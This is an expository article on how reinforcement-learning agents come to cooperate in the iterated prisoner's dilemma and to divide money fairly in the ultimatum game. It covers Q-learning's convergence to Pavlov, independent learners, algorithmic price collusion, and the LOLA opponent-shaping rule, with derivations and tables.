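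**Pavlov.** Both players now cooperate in every round, and the only correction is

Q(CC, C) ← (1 − α)Q(CC, C) + α[R + γQ(CC, C)]

This entry rises from 8 towards R/(1 − γ) = 10, so it stays above the estimate for defecting. The last condition is that it starts below 10. The agent has never visited the situations where only one player defected, so it still defects there, which makes the complete policy Pavlov. Each change takes time inversely proportional to the learning rate.

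When Bertrand and colleagues broke any one of these conditions in their simulations, the agent didn't reach Pavlov. The failures follow from the equations. In the example, if Q(DD, C) starts at 2, the estimate for defecting levels off at 2.5 and the players defect forever. If Q(CC, C) starts at 5, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation levels off above 5, and the players keep alternating. If Q(CC, C) starts at 11, it falls once they cooperate and can drop below the estimate for defecting, in which case they defect again, at least for a time.

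A second theorem allows exploration. If α and ε are small enough, the agent reaches a cooperative policy with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The theorem counts lose-shift as cooperative, although players using it cooperate only every second round. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, with 100 runs for each combination of α and ε, smaller values of both made cooperation more likely, and at ε = 0.2 it never occurred. Bertrand and colleagues also replaced the table with a small neural network, whose starting estimates were not set by hand. They trained it first against a random player, which taught it to defect, and then against itself. It reached Pavlov after about 6,000 updates.

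The proof depends heavily on self-play. Both players read from the same table, so without exploration they always make the same move. The agent is never exploited when it tries cooperating, because its copy tries it in the same round. In effect, it only has to discover that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, which is far easier than the problem two separate learners face. The policy it learns doesn't rely on self-play, however, because two separate Pavlov players are also in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when γ is above the threshold.

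### Pavlov compared with tit-for-tat

Bertrand and colleagues call a policy a fixed point if an agent playing against itself, with correct estimates, would keep it. Only three symmetric memory-one policies qualify: always defect, Pavlov and grim trigger, whose memory-one form cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat does not qualify, for the same reason that it is generally not subgame perfect. Geng and colleagues find that a learner facing tit-for-tat learns to always cooperate if it gives future rewards enough weight, and to always defect otherwise.

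A self-interested player is willing to carry out Pavlov's punishment. After one player defects alone, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Defecting in that next round is each player's best reply because the other is also defecting. In this respect, Pavlov is a firmer basis for cooperation than tit-for-tat, but it does worse against other kinds of players, as the table shows for R = 4.

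| Situation | Tit-for-tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| The other player always defects | Earns 0 once, then 1 per round | Alternates between 0 and 1 |
| One of two copies defects by mistake | They take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 each | One round of mutual defection, then 4 each |
| The player defects by mistake on an unconditional cooperator | Cooperates again in the next round | Keeps defecting |

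In this game, a permanent defector gets less from a Pavlov player than the 4 per round that two Pavlov players earn. But the Pavlov player gets only 0.5 per round from such a partner. The last row shows a different weakness, which is that a Pavlov player will take advantage of a partner who never retaliates, and a single mistake is enough to start this. Two Q-learners that have reached Pavlov are cooperating in a real sense, because each would earn less by defecting against the other. But they have learned how to treat a partner like themselves, and self-play gives them little experience of other kinds of partner.

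### Two separate learners

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, dropped the self-play assumption. They gave each player its own randomly initialized estimates and used a close relative of Q-learning. They first removed chance from the learning process by updating on exact averages. At best, 40–50% of starting points then led to Pavlov, and only if the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1.

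Chance helped the agents cooperate. When they learned from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 actual rounds, more than 80% of pairs ended at Pavlov. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations dislodge learners from the other equilibria more easily than from Pavlov. In their runs, the shares of pairs at always defect and at grim trigger first rose and then fell, which fits this explanation. But reaching high cooperation took around 100,000 rounds with batches and around a million when the agents updated after every round.

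Geng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a game in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. Grim trigger is stable there if γ exceeds c/b, and Pavlov if γ exceeds c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, these thresholds are 0.2 and 0.25. Grim trigger can therefore be stable with less patient players, but a single exploratory defection can end cooperation, and the strategy becomes unstable when γ is large and exploration is rare. In simulations with γ = 0.999, agents that began by defecting moved to Pavlov. Smaller batches increase the random fluctuations and so speed up the escape from defection, although they demonstrated this in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round.

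*Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also links high cooperation to Pavlov, and finds this cooperation when agents keep old experience and look far ahead.

The same paper identifies tolerance of exploitation as a possible early sign that cooperation will break down. In the studies that Zheng and colleagues review, short-sighted agents that learn from past experience still cooperate at a moderate level, while agents that discard their experience defect. Payoffs are nearly equal across most combinations of learning rate and discount factor, but become very unequal near the boundaries between cooperation and defection.

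The least favourable recent evidence comes from *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of human subjects in the same twelve versions of the IPD, combining three rewards for mutual cooperation with four discount factors. Humans cooperated more in all twelve, and significantly more in eight. The algorithms never cooperated when both the reward and the discount factor were low. Algorithms that explored more did cooperate more than humans, but only when both the reward and the discount factor were very high.

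Some of these Q-learners played Pavlov, which humans rarely do. Others cooperated only after mutual defection, so a pair of them cooperated in half of all rounds. Kasberger and colleagues call this strategy "win-shift, lose-shift" and describe it as previously undocumented, but it is the same policy as the lose-shift stage in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. Learning can evidently stop at this stage, which the proof treats as a step on the way to Pavlov. Some algorithms also played tit-for-tat, even though it isn't a fixed point. One likely reason is that learners who have settled into cooperation seldom meet a defection, so they have little chance to unlearn retaliation.

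The mix of strategies also changed when Kasberger and colleagues rematched the algorithms within larger groups instead of keeping the same pairs together. The win-shift, lose-shift strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues more generally that a reported cooperation rate reflects the policies available to the agents, the discount factor and any shared source of randomness at least as much as the learning algorithm. A comparison of two algorithms is informative only if these factors are the same for both.

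### When cooperation is collusion

Economists study the same behaviour between competing sellers, where they call it collusion. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other seller. Sellers who collude sustain high prices by punishing anyone who undercuts. This raises their total payoff, but their customers, who don't appear in the payoff table, pay higher prices.

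In simulated markets, Q-learning programs often arrive at such prices without instructions to do so. Kasberger and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which average prices drop after one program undercuts, then gradually climb back. Pavlov is a very short version of this, with a price war that lasts one round. Bertrand and colleagues cite some evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted the tools, as one would expect if the programs had learned to respond to each other.

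## Learning to split without shaping: independent learners in the ultimatum game

Independent learners easily reach agreement in the ultimatum game because a responder earns more by accepting than by refusing. Naive learners waste most of the available payoff in the IPD, but in the ultimatum game two of them collect nearly the whole $10, with $8 going to the proposer.

Several studies nevertheless report that learning agents come to divide money fairly, but "learning fairness" can mean three things in these studies. Sometimes the proposer learns that fair offers earn more because the responder will refuse anything less. Sometimes generous offers persist only because the responder is so slow to learn to accept less that the experiment ends first. And sometimes the researchers include fairness in the reward, so the agents are not rewarded for money alone. Longer training removes the second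 kind of fairness but not the other two.

### How naive learners reach the unfair split

In the binary game, the gradient Hutter derives for the responder, B, always points towards accepting, while the proposer A's gradient points towards the fair offer only while p_accept is below 5/8. The table follows two agents that both start with probabilities of one half and update simultaneously with a step size of 1.

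| Updates | p_fair | p_accept | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | $4.50 | $3.00 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.562 | $4.78 | $3.30 |
| 2 | 0.592 | 0.614 | $4.97 | $3.46 |
| 3 | 0.597 | 0.659 | $5.11 | $3.52 |
| 6 | 0.492 | 0.767 | $5.58 | $3.24 |
| 10 | 0.203 | 0.874 | $6.59 | $2.41 |

A makes fair offers more often over the first three updates, because B still refuses unfair offers often enough that they earn A less on average. The third update raises p_accept above 5/8, so from the fourth update on A shifts towards the unfair offer. B's payoff peaks at $3.52 and is below its starting level by the eighth update. Each of B's updates would have raised B's payoff if A's policy had stayed fixed. The loss comes from A's reaction to those updates, which B's gradient doesn't account for but opponent shaping does.

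### How long fair offers can last

If B starts by accepting less often, fair offers last longer. The next table assumes that steps are very small and p_fair starts at one half. Learning time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size.

| Starting p_accept | Highest p_fair reached | Learning time until p_accept passes 5/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 0.9993 | about 1,900 |
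| 0.1 | all but 1 in 700 million | about 900 million |

The last pair also ends at the unfair split, although it would look perfectly fair in any experiment. As A's unfair offers become rare, the logistic function slows A's learning, so the probability of an unfair offer shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the learning time. B's parameter rises at a rate proportional to this probability, so its total increase grows like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. B's probability of accepting an unfair offer therefore always reaches 5/8 eventually.

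The outcome is different if the agents adjust the probabilities themselves and stop at 0 and 1. Without the slope of the logistic function, A's rate of change is 5 − 8p_accept and B's is 2(1 − p_fair). Now p_fair can actually reach 1, at which point B's gradient is zero and learning stops. With small steps, this happens if p_accept starts below 5/8 and

p_fair ≥ 2p_accept − 1/4

The condition holds for three eighths of all possible starting points. Two agents that start at one half each still end at the unfair split, because 1/2 is less than 3/4. So even for naive learners in the same game, whether fair offers survive depends on how the programmer represents a strategy. Where they do survive, B keeps its threat to refuse only because it no longer receives the unfair offers that would teach it to accept them. If the proposer occasionally made an unfair offer by mistake, B would start learning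 to accept them again.

### Why responders are slow to accept less

Economists proposed that slow learning could explain human play well before the research on opponent shaping. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) models a player who has a number, called a propensity, for each strategy and chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to their propensities. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the strategy just used. As the propensities grow, each new payoff changes the probabilities less, so learning slows down.

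Roth and Erev simplified the game to a sum of 10, of which the proposer demands between 1 and 9. The responder's strategy is the highest demand it will accept. If a player starts with a total propensity of 10 spread evenly over the nine strategies, it has an 11% chance of choosing each one. A proposer who successfully demands 5 then has a 41% chance of demanding 5 again. A responder who accepts a demand of 9 receives only 1, so its chance of using the same strategy again rises only to 19%. When the responder refuses, neither player's propensities change.

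Proposers therefore tend to move away from high demands before responders have learned much from them. Once proposers have settled on a demand of 5, responders who would accept demands up to 5 earn as much as those who would accept demands up to 9, so responders no longer learn from their payoffs to accept higher demands. Roth and Erev also point out that small payoffs slow the second player's learning, though in a related game about paying for a public good.

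They ran 100 simulations from random starting propensities for each version of the model. In one version, players permanently dropped any strategy whose probability fell below 1%. In another, players kept experimenting with neighbouring strategies and gradually forgot old payoffs. The table shows in how many simulations each demand was the most common after 100,000 rounds.

| Most common demand | Players drop rare strategies | Players experiment and forget |
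|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 6 | 23 | 0 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 |
| 8 | 17 | 80 |
| 9 | 5 | 12 |

In all five longer simulations with forgetting, the proposer was demanding 9 by round 1,000,000. The versions behaved much alike for the first 10,000 rounds, far longer than any experiment with people. Roth and Erev therefore argue that the intermediate stage of learning matters more for predicting human behaviour than its end point.

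The evidence comes from subjects in four countries who each played ten rounds, with a new partner every time. In the first round, the most common demand in every country was half the money. By the tenth round it was still half in the United States and Slovenia, but it was 60% in Israel, and in Japan 55% and 60% were the most common. Simulations of the learning rule that started from each country's first-round behaviour diverged in much the same way. In a market game where several buyers bid for one object, the same rule quickly reached the extreme equilibrium, as the subjects did. This supports the model, because a rule that learned slowly in every game would not have matched the subjects' behaviour in the market game.

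But slow learning doesn't favor the equal split. A demand of 5 was the most common in only 18 of the 100 simulations without forgetting, and a demand of 6 in 23. The model explains why people who begin near an equal split may stay there for a while, but not why they begin there.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, give a reason why low offers might stay unprofitable in the long run. They model a large population of proposers and another of responders using replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. The players divide 40 units. When every offer and every minimum acceptable offer is equally common at first, the proposers settle on an offer of 9 units, or 22.5%.

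They then add noise by assuming that some players learn from the wrong game and so pick a strategy at random. The final offer depends on which side makes more mistakes. If 1% of proposers err, it varies with the responders' error rate as follows.

| Responders who err | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 1 |

Gale and colleagues expect responders to err more than proposers, because people pay less attention when little is at stake. A responder who refuses a tiny offer loses almost nothing, while the proposer may lose nearly the whole sum. When the researchers let the error rates depend on the stakes, responders did err more, and the final offer was 9 in all sixteen settings they report.

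In a version with only two offers, the proposer either splits 4 units equally or keeps 3 and offers 1. Responders' errors pull their acceptance rate for the low offer towards one half, where the equal offer is the proposer's best choice. Proposers' errors produce low offers, and responders learn from these to accept. The equal offer can last only if responders err more than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as often as proposers. For splits of 5/5 and 8/2, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4 + √15, or about 7.9.

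This condition is stricter than the one in the full game, where equal error rates still led to an offer of 7. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* warns about such differences and argues that a two-offer version is more useful when the analysis explicitly relates it to the full game.

A more serious objection is that the mistakes are biased. In their review *Evolution and the ultimatum game: Why do people reject unfair offers?*, Akdeniz and van Veelen find that bias in the random changes of strategy is the main driver of these results. A responder who picks a minimum at random from 1 to 40 will on average demand about half the money, so the errors push responders towards refusing low offers. Gale and colleagues acknowledge part of this. When they concentrated responders' errors near zero, the final offers fell, and they ask readers not to remember the paper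 for the figure of 20%. The model also does not produce an equal split. The final offer hardly moved even when up to 95% of the erring players used the equal split.

### When refusing pays

The players in these models learn from the payoff of a single round. A responder who will meet the same proposer again has a better reason to refuse, one that does not depend on slow learning or mistakes. In the binary game, accepting $2 in every round is worth 2/(1 − γ). If one refusal persuades the proposer to offer $5 from then on, refusing is worth 5γ/(1 − γ), which is more when γ is above 2/5. If the proposer expects the refusals to continue, it does better to offer $5, since it would otherwise get nothing.

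Q-learners can discover this because their estimates include future payoffs. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let two Q-learners divide a sum of 1 and swap roles after every round. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chose one of the same three amounts as its minimum. Each agent had one table of estimates for proposing and another for responding. Both tables covered nine situations, one for each combination of the previous round's offer and minimum. The agents explored 1% of the time, and the researchers recorded their choices after 100 million rounds, averaging over 100 runs.

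Agents with a low learning rate and a high discount factor mostly offered and demanded half. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, nearly all choices were fair when the low offer was 0.1, about 80% when it was 0.25, and roughly half when it was 0.45. The size of the high offer made little difference.

Learning had two stages. In the first 60,000 rounds or so, the agents abandoned combinations that led to refusals, and they also gave up the high offer. Three combinations were left:

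- **Low offer, low minimum.** The responder sometimes insists on half, because its estimates promise higher payoffs later. If the proposer raises its offer, the pair stays at the equal split. If not, the responder goes back to accepting the low offer.
- **Equal offer, low minimum.** The responder gets half and has no immediate reason to insist on it. The proposer discovers that it can offer less, and the pair moves to the low offer.
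- **Equal offer, equal minimum.** Both agents keep earning half, and their estimates for these choices grow firmer. Early on, a responder that happens to lower its minimum can still lose the equal split.

Once a pair had formed firm preferences, exploration rarely changed them. A figure of 80% therefore mostly reflects the share of pairs that reached the equal split, rather than how often each pair used it.

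The simple calculation about refusing fits these results well. With a low offer of l and an equal offer of 0.5, refusing once is worthwhile if 0.5γ > l, or γ > 2l. Zheng and colleagues found fair and unfair play about equally common at l = 0.45 with γ = 0.9 and at l = 0.3 with γ = 0.6, and both cases satisfy γ = 2l exactly. The learning rate also matters, because an agent has to remember what followed a refusal. At α = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the agents overwrote their experience so quickly that play kept moving among the three combinations. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, only the low offer and the low minimum remained.

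Zheng and colleagues found very similar results whether the agents took turns in the two roles, were assigned them at random or kept the same role throughout. This fairness therefore does not depend on a proposer being generous because it will soon be the responder. The agents do need a lasting partner, patience and a slow enough learning rate. Fairness was profitable for them, and it lasted for 100 million rounds.

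### What the proposer can see

A refusal can change the proposer's behaviour only if the proposer can respond to it. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, tested this with fixed roles and the same three amounts. When both agents could see both previous choices, agents rewarded only for money made fair choices about 85% of the time. Fair choices disappeared, and both sides settled on the low amount, when the proposer could see only its own last offer and the responder could still see both choices.

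The Q-learning rule suggests why. A proposer that sees both choices has a separate row in its table for the case where it offered 0.3 and the responder insisted on 0.5. It can learn to respond with an equal offer, and in the simulations of Zheng and colleagues the pair moved from there to the equal split more than 70% of the time. A proposer that sees only its own offer uses the same row whether the responder accepted or refused. If its low offer has always succeeded, its estimate for repeating that offer is 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. One refusal at α = 0.1 lowers this to 6.93, far too little to make the equal offer look better. The responder would have to keep refusing, giving up 0.3 each time, until the estimate had fallen far enough.

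Neither arrangement quite matches a real negotiation. In the fuller view, the proposer sees the least that the responder would have taken, which an accepted offer doesn't normally reveal. In the narrower view, it doesn't see refusals, though a real proposer would. A more realistic test would use a proposer that remembers its last offer and whether the responder accepted it.

### Repeated play without foresight

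Repetition helps some kinds of adaptive players more than others. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) study populations in which successful strategies spread and new ones occasionally appear at random. Individuals do not estimate future payoffs. The proposer offers either half or a small share l, and the responder demands one of the same two amounts. Each player's choice depends only on the other's previous move, and another round follows with probability δ.

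One of their strategies is the "complier", which begins with the high amount and then copies the other player's last move. Two compliers share equally in every round. A proposer who always offers the low share gets nothing from a complying responder in the first round, but the responder then lowers its demand, and the proposer gets 1 − l in every later round. Its average payoff, weighted by the chance that each round takes place, is δ(1 − l). Two compliers therefore resist a pair that always plays low only if

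δ < 0.5/(1 − l)

With an 8/2 split, l is 0.2 and the limit is 5/8, the same as in the one-round game, because δ now replaces the probability that the responder accepts. A complying proposer and a responder who always demands half resist the same invaders at any δ, because that responder never gives in.

These results concern only one pair of invaders. None of the fair pairs Mandal and colleagues examined could resist a complying proposer paired with a responder who always accepts the low share. When everyone already offers half, a responder who would accept less loses nothing, as in the 1995 models. In simulations with 50 proposers and 50 responders that all started with unfair strategies, fair play was more common after 100,000 generations at δ = 0.3 than at δ = 0.9.

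Longer games therefore made these populations less fair, while greater patience made Q-learners fairer. These findings are compatible because a patient Q-learner can learn to hold out for the rewards that follow a refusal, whereas a complying responder gives in after one round regardless of what future rounds are worth. With a complying responder, a longer game only gives an unfair proposer more rounds to profit.

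### Reputation with changing partners

A responder who never meets the same proposer twice can't recover what it loses by refusing an offer from that proposer, but other proposers may offer it more if they learn of the refusal. Nowak, Page and Sigmund's reputation model (2000) is based on this idea. According to the research summarized in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023), populations in which players copy more successful players often move towards offering nothing and accepting anything. They move towards fairer offers instead if proposers know which offers a responder has accepted in the past.

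In the binary game, this may take little information. A responder who accepts $2 gains $2 now but loses $3 with every later proposer who hears of it and offers $2 instead of $5. Refusing is worthwhile if the expected number of such proposers is more than two thirds. Reputation thus makes refusing low offers profitable even for a responder with no taste for fairness, provided that proposers use the information and the responder can't easily falsify its record.

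Reputation does not clearly help every type of learner. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008) studied large networks of agents that could offer or demand any amount. They found no convincing benefit from reputation, but letting agents replace their links to uncooperative partners greatly improved their ability to agree.

### Fairness written into the reward

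The most direct way to get fair splits is to reward the agents for them, for example with the inequity-aversion model of Fehr and Schmidt (1999), which Hughes and colleagues adapted for learning agents. In that model, α is the dislike of having less than the other player, not a learning rate, and β is the dislike of having more.

Adding these terms changes the naive gradients in a simple way. A responder who accepts the 8/2 split now gets 2 − 6α instead of 2, so its gradient becomes

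(2 − 6α)(1 − p_fair) × p_accept(1 − p_accept)

If α is above 1/3, this is negative everywhere and the responder learns to refuse. Its acceptance rate eventually falls below 5/8, after which a proposer who cares only about money moves towards the fair offer. The pair ends at the fair offer from any starting point. Changing only the responder's reward therefore makes fair offers the final outcome rather than a temporary phase, with the same learning rule and no repeated play.

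Changing only the proposer's reward works differently. Its gradient becomes

(5 − (8 − 6β)p_accept) × p_fair(1 − p_fair)

and it favours the fair offer at every acceptance rate if β is above 1/2. That proposer shares equally even with a responder who would accept anything.

De Jong and colleagues report that in their earlier work, up to 100 agents with this kind of utility bargained at the same time and reached stable agreements that resembled human ones. In their later study they dropped the utility function and could instead include agents with a fixed, human-like strategy for the others to adapt to. Any division succeeds in such a population if enough agents agree on it, so the fixed agents are there to steer the others toward a fair one.

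The learning rule also built in some readiness to compromise. When both actions that an agent compared had earned nothing, the rule moved a proposer towards offering more and a responder towards demanding less. The agents' agreements are therefore weak evidence about what they would learn from payoffs alone.

In a study dated September 2026, Zhang and colleagues added a separate fairness objective to Q-learning. Each agent kept one table of estimates for money and another for a fairness bonus it received whenever the two payoffs were equal. It chose actions by a weighted sum of the two estimates, with weight ω on the fairness bonus. As ω increased, the share of equal offers rose from about 85% to nearly 100%.

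The responders' behaviour was less regular. With a bonus of 0.2, most insisted on half at ω = 0.2, would have accepted the low offer at ω = 0.5, and insisted on half again at ω = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues call the responders in the middle range "forgiving". Proposers in that range already wanted to offer half, so setting a low minimum did not reduce the responders' payoffs. At ω close to 1, the three minimums were about equally common, including the one that led to a refusal. The bonus counts two payoffs of zero as equal, so an agent that cares only about the bonus has no reason to prefer an agreement.

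Gale and colleagues object to explaining human behaviour with such terms. They argue that a researcher who can choose the notion of fairness can justify a very wide range of outcomes without explaining where the notion came from. The objection is weaker when the aim is to build agents that divide things fairly, because the designer then supplies the notion on purpose. It still applies to any claim that such agents discovered fairness for themselves.

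The categories can also occur together in a single pair of agents. In the experiment where the proposer saw only its own last offer, Zhang and colleagues gave the fairness bonus to the responder alone. When the bonus and its weight were large enough, both agents moved from the low amount to the equal split. The responder's fairness was written into its reward, while the proposer, still rewarded only for money, offered half because the responder would reject anything less. Its offers alone would not distinguish it from a proposer whose reward strongly penalizes getting more than the responder. To tell the two proposers apart, one could pair each with a responder that accepts every offer and let both proposers continue to learn. The proposer rewarded only for money would learn to offer less.

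## Opponent shaping: the LOLA rule in both games

A naive responder in the ultimatum game loses out because its updates ignore how the proposer will react to them. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes this reaction into account. A LOLA agent is as selfish as a naive learner, but it calculates the other agent's next update and how its own strategy affects that update.

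### Deriving the rule

Suppose that agents 1 and 2 have one parameter each, θ₁ and θ₂, and that their values are V₁ and V₂. A naive agent 1 treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent 1 assumes instead that agent 2 is about to take a naive step, whose size depends on the look-ahead rate η:

Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Agent 1 then tries to increase the value it will have after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives

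V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The added term is the size of agent 2's step multiplied by how much each unit of that step changes agent 1's expected return. Agent 1's parameter affects both factors, so differentiating the whole expression with respect to θ₁ gives three terms. The names of the last two come from Hutter.

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∂V₁/∂θ₁ | What agent 1 gains if agent 2 stays put |
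| Anticipate | Δθ₂ × ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ | How agent 2's coming step changes agent 1's best direction |
| Shape | η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ | What agent 1 gains by changing that step |

Foerster and colleagues drop the "anticipate" term to concentrate on shaping. With a step size of α, their rule is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α[∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂]

OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) explains the shaping term with two agents, Alice and Bob. One of its factors measures how Alice's return depends on Bob's policy, and the other measures how Bob's learning step depends on hers. If their product is positive, Alice can make Bob's next step better for her by increasing her parameter. Each memory-one policy has five parameters, so there are 25 second derivatives, and the rule adds up their contributions.

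Anticipation without shaping does not seem to be enough for cooperation. Willi and colleagues proved that competitive gradient descent amounts to repeated anticipation with no shaping. When they tested it in the IPD, it led to mutual defection even at a look-ahead rate of 1, where LOLA found tit-for-tat.

### Why reciprocity becomes worth learning

We can show what the shaping term does with the same simplified IPD we used to explain why naive learners defect. The payoffs are the same, and γ = 0.9. Player A again cooperates half the time and learns only by changing this overall rate. Player B cooperates with probability a after A cooperates and b after A defects, and both probabilities start at one half.

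A naive B lowers both a and b, to save the 1.5 that cooperating costs on average. A LOLA agent in B's place also considers A's next step, because A's cooperation is worth 3.5 to B. Raising a gives A more reason to cooperate, while raising b gives A less. When the logistic slopes are included, B's updates are

for a: −0.169 + 0.148η

for b: −0.169 − 0.197η

B's probability of cooperating after a defection, b, falls at any look-ahead rate η, and faster than for a naive learner. Its probability of cooperating after cooperation, a, rises once η exceeds 8/7, or about 1.14. Above that threshold, B moves towards tit-for-tat, because the difference between a and b makes cooperation worthwhile for A.

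Defecting after a defection raises B's payoff in that same round, so B can learn it without look-ahead. But a naive learner has no reason to treat a cooperator better than a defector. The shaping term gives it one by accounting for the partner's learning, since a partner who is treated the same either way will learn to defect.

The threshold of 8/7 applies only to these payoffs. If every payoff is multiplied by 10, the naive term becomes 10 times larger and the shaping term 100 times larger, so a look-ahead rate one tenth as large has the same effect. Look-ahead rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the payoffs are on the same scale. The definition of value also affects the scale. Foerster and colleagues have their agents maximise the total discounted return, which is 25 times the normalised return at their γ of 0.96.

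### Two LOLA agents in the IPD

In their main experiment, Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents and pairs of naive learners with memory-one policies, using 50 runs for each. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 per round and mutual defection −2. In one version, the agents calculated exact gradients from the payoff formula and both players' policies. In the other, they estimated policy gradients from sampled games. The table shows the results at the end of training.

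| Pair | Gradients | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Probability of tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | −1.98 | 0.14 | 20.8% |
| LOLA | Exact | −1.06 | 0.19 | 81.0% |
| Naive | Estimated | −1.98 | 0.00 | 20.0% |
| LOLA | Estimated | −1.17 | 0.34 | 66.4% |

With exact gradients, LOLA pairs gained 94% of the payoff difference between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, while naive pairs gained 2%. The plotted policies support the comparison better than the tit-for-tat percentages, since permanent defection partly matches tit-for-tat. Naive learners learned to defect in every situation. In most cases, the LOLA agents cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's previous move. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised to see this strategy appear on its own. Lee and colleagues reran the exact-gradient version and got payoffs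 of −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

Cooperation depends on the look-ahead rate. At a rate of 0.03, every method Willi and colleagues tried in the IPD, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection. Hutter varied the rate from 0.1 to 100 with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0. After 1,000 updates, mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome for rates between roughly 1 and 10. An agent with a very low rate is almost naive, while one with a very high rate extrapolates the other's current gradient over a long distance, even though that gradient would change along the way.

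Estimated gradients are noisier than exact ones. To estimate the second derivatives, an agent multiplies the other player's rewards by two sums, which measure how each player's parameters affected the likelihood of the moves that player made. Chance affects both sums, and multiplying them compounds the noise. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games to reduce the noise, and OpenAI lists the resulting demands on memory and computation among LOLA's drawbacks. The larger standard deviation in the table means results varied more from run to run than with exact gradients.

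In all of these runs the agents could read each other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them from the other agent's moves, but only in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Each coin therefore added an average of about 0.6 points to the pair's total in the first case and about 0.2 in the second.

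Lee and colleagues later tried opponent modelling in the IPD itself, over 50 matches of 20 rounds. Each method played against a copy of itself, and they rescaled its average reward so that the worst tournament entrant scored 0 and the best scored 1. LOLA with opponent modelling scored 0.43 and naive learners scored 0.03. These averages include the time the agents spent learning.

### Teaching a proposer to share

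The binary ultimatum game has a single round, so the responder cannot gain anything later in the same game by refusing an offer. But if the two agents keep playing and updating, a refusal can change the offers in later games by changing what the proposer learns. LOLA lets the responder take this effect into account.

For responder B, the two factors in the shaping term are

∂V_B/∂θ_A = (5 − 2p_accept) × p_fair(1 − p_fair)

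∂²V_A/∂θ_A∂θ_B = −8 × p_fair(1 − p_fair) × p_accept(1 − p_accept)

The first is positive because B benefits from fairer offers. The second is negative because A has less reason to make fair offers when B accepts more of the unfair ones. Adding η times their product to B's naive gradient gives an update of p_accept(1 − p_accept) times

2(1 − p_fair) − 8η(5 − 2p_accept) × p_fair²(1 − p_fair)²

If both probabilities are one half, this expression equals 1 − 2η, so the responder learns to accept more often when η is below 0.5 and to refuse more often when it is above.

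Proposer A can shape B's learning too. Its update is p_fair(1 − p_fair) times

5 − 8p_accept − 16η(1 − p_fair) × p_accept²(1 − p_accept)²

A's shaping term is always negative, so it pushes A toward unfair offers. The more unfair offers B receives, the more B gains by learning to accept them, and A benefits when B does. A therefore starts to prefer unfair offers at a lower p_accept than a naive proposer does, about 0.56 instead of 0.625 when η = 1 and p_fair = 0.5.

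When both parameters are one half, B's shaping term is four times as large as A's. Each agent would gain equally from a small change in the other's parameter, but A's gradient responds four times as strongly to B's strategy as B's does to A's, because an accepted unfair offer pays A $8 and B only $2.

The next table follows two LOLA agents with η = 1 and a step size of 1, both starting from one half.

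| Updates | p_fair | p_accept | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | $4.50 | $3.00 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.438 | $4.30 | $3.07 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.372 | $4.18 | $3.28 |
| 3 | 0.687 | 0.311 | $4.21 | $3.63 |
| 6 | 0.893 | 0.235 | $4.67 | $4.51 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.230 | $4.85 | $4.79 |

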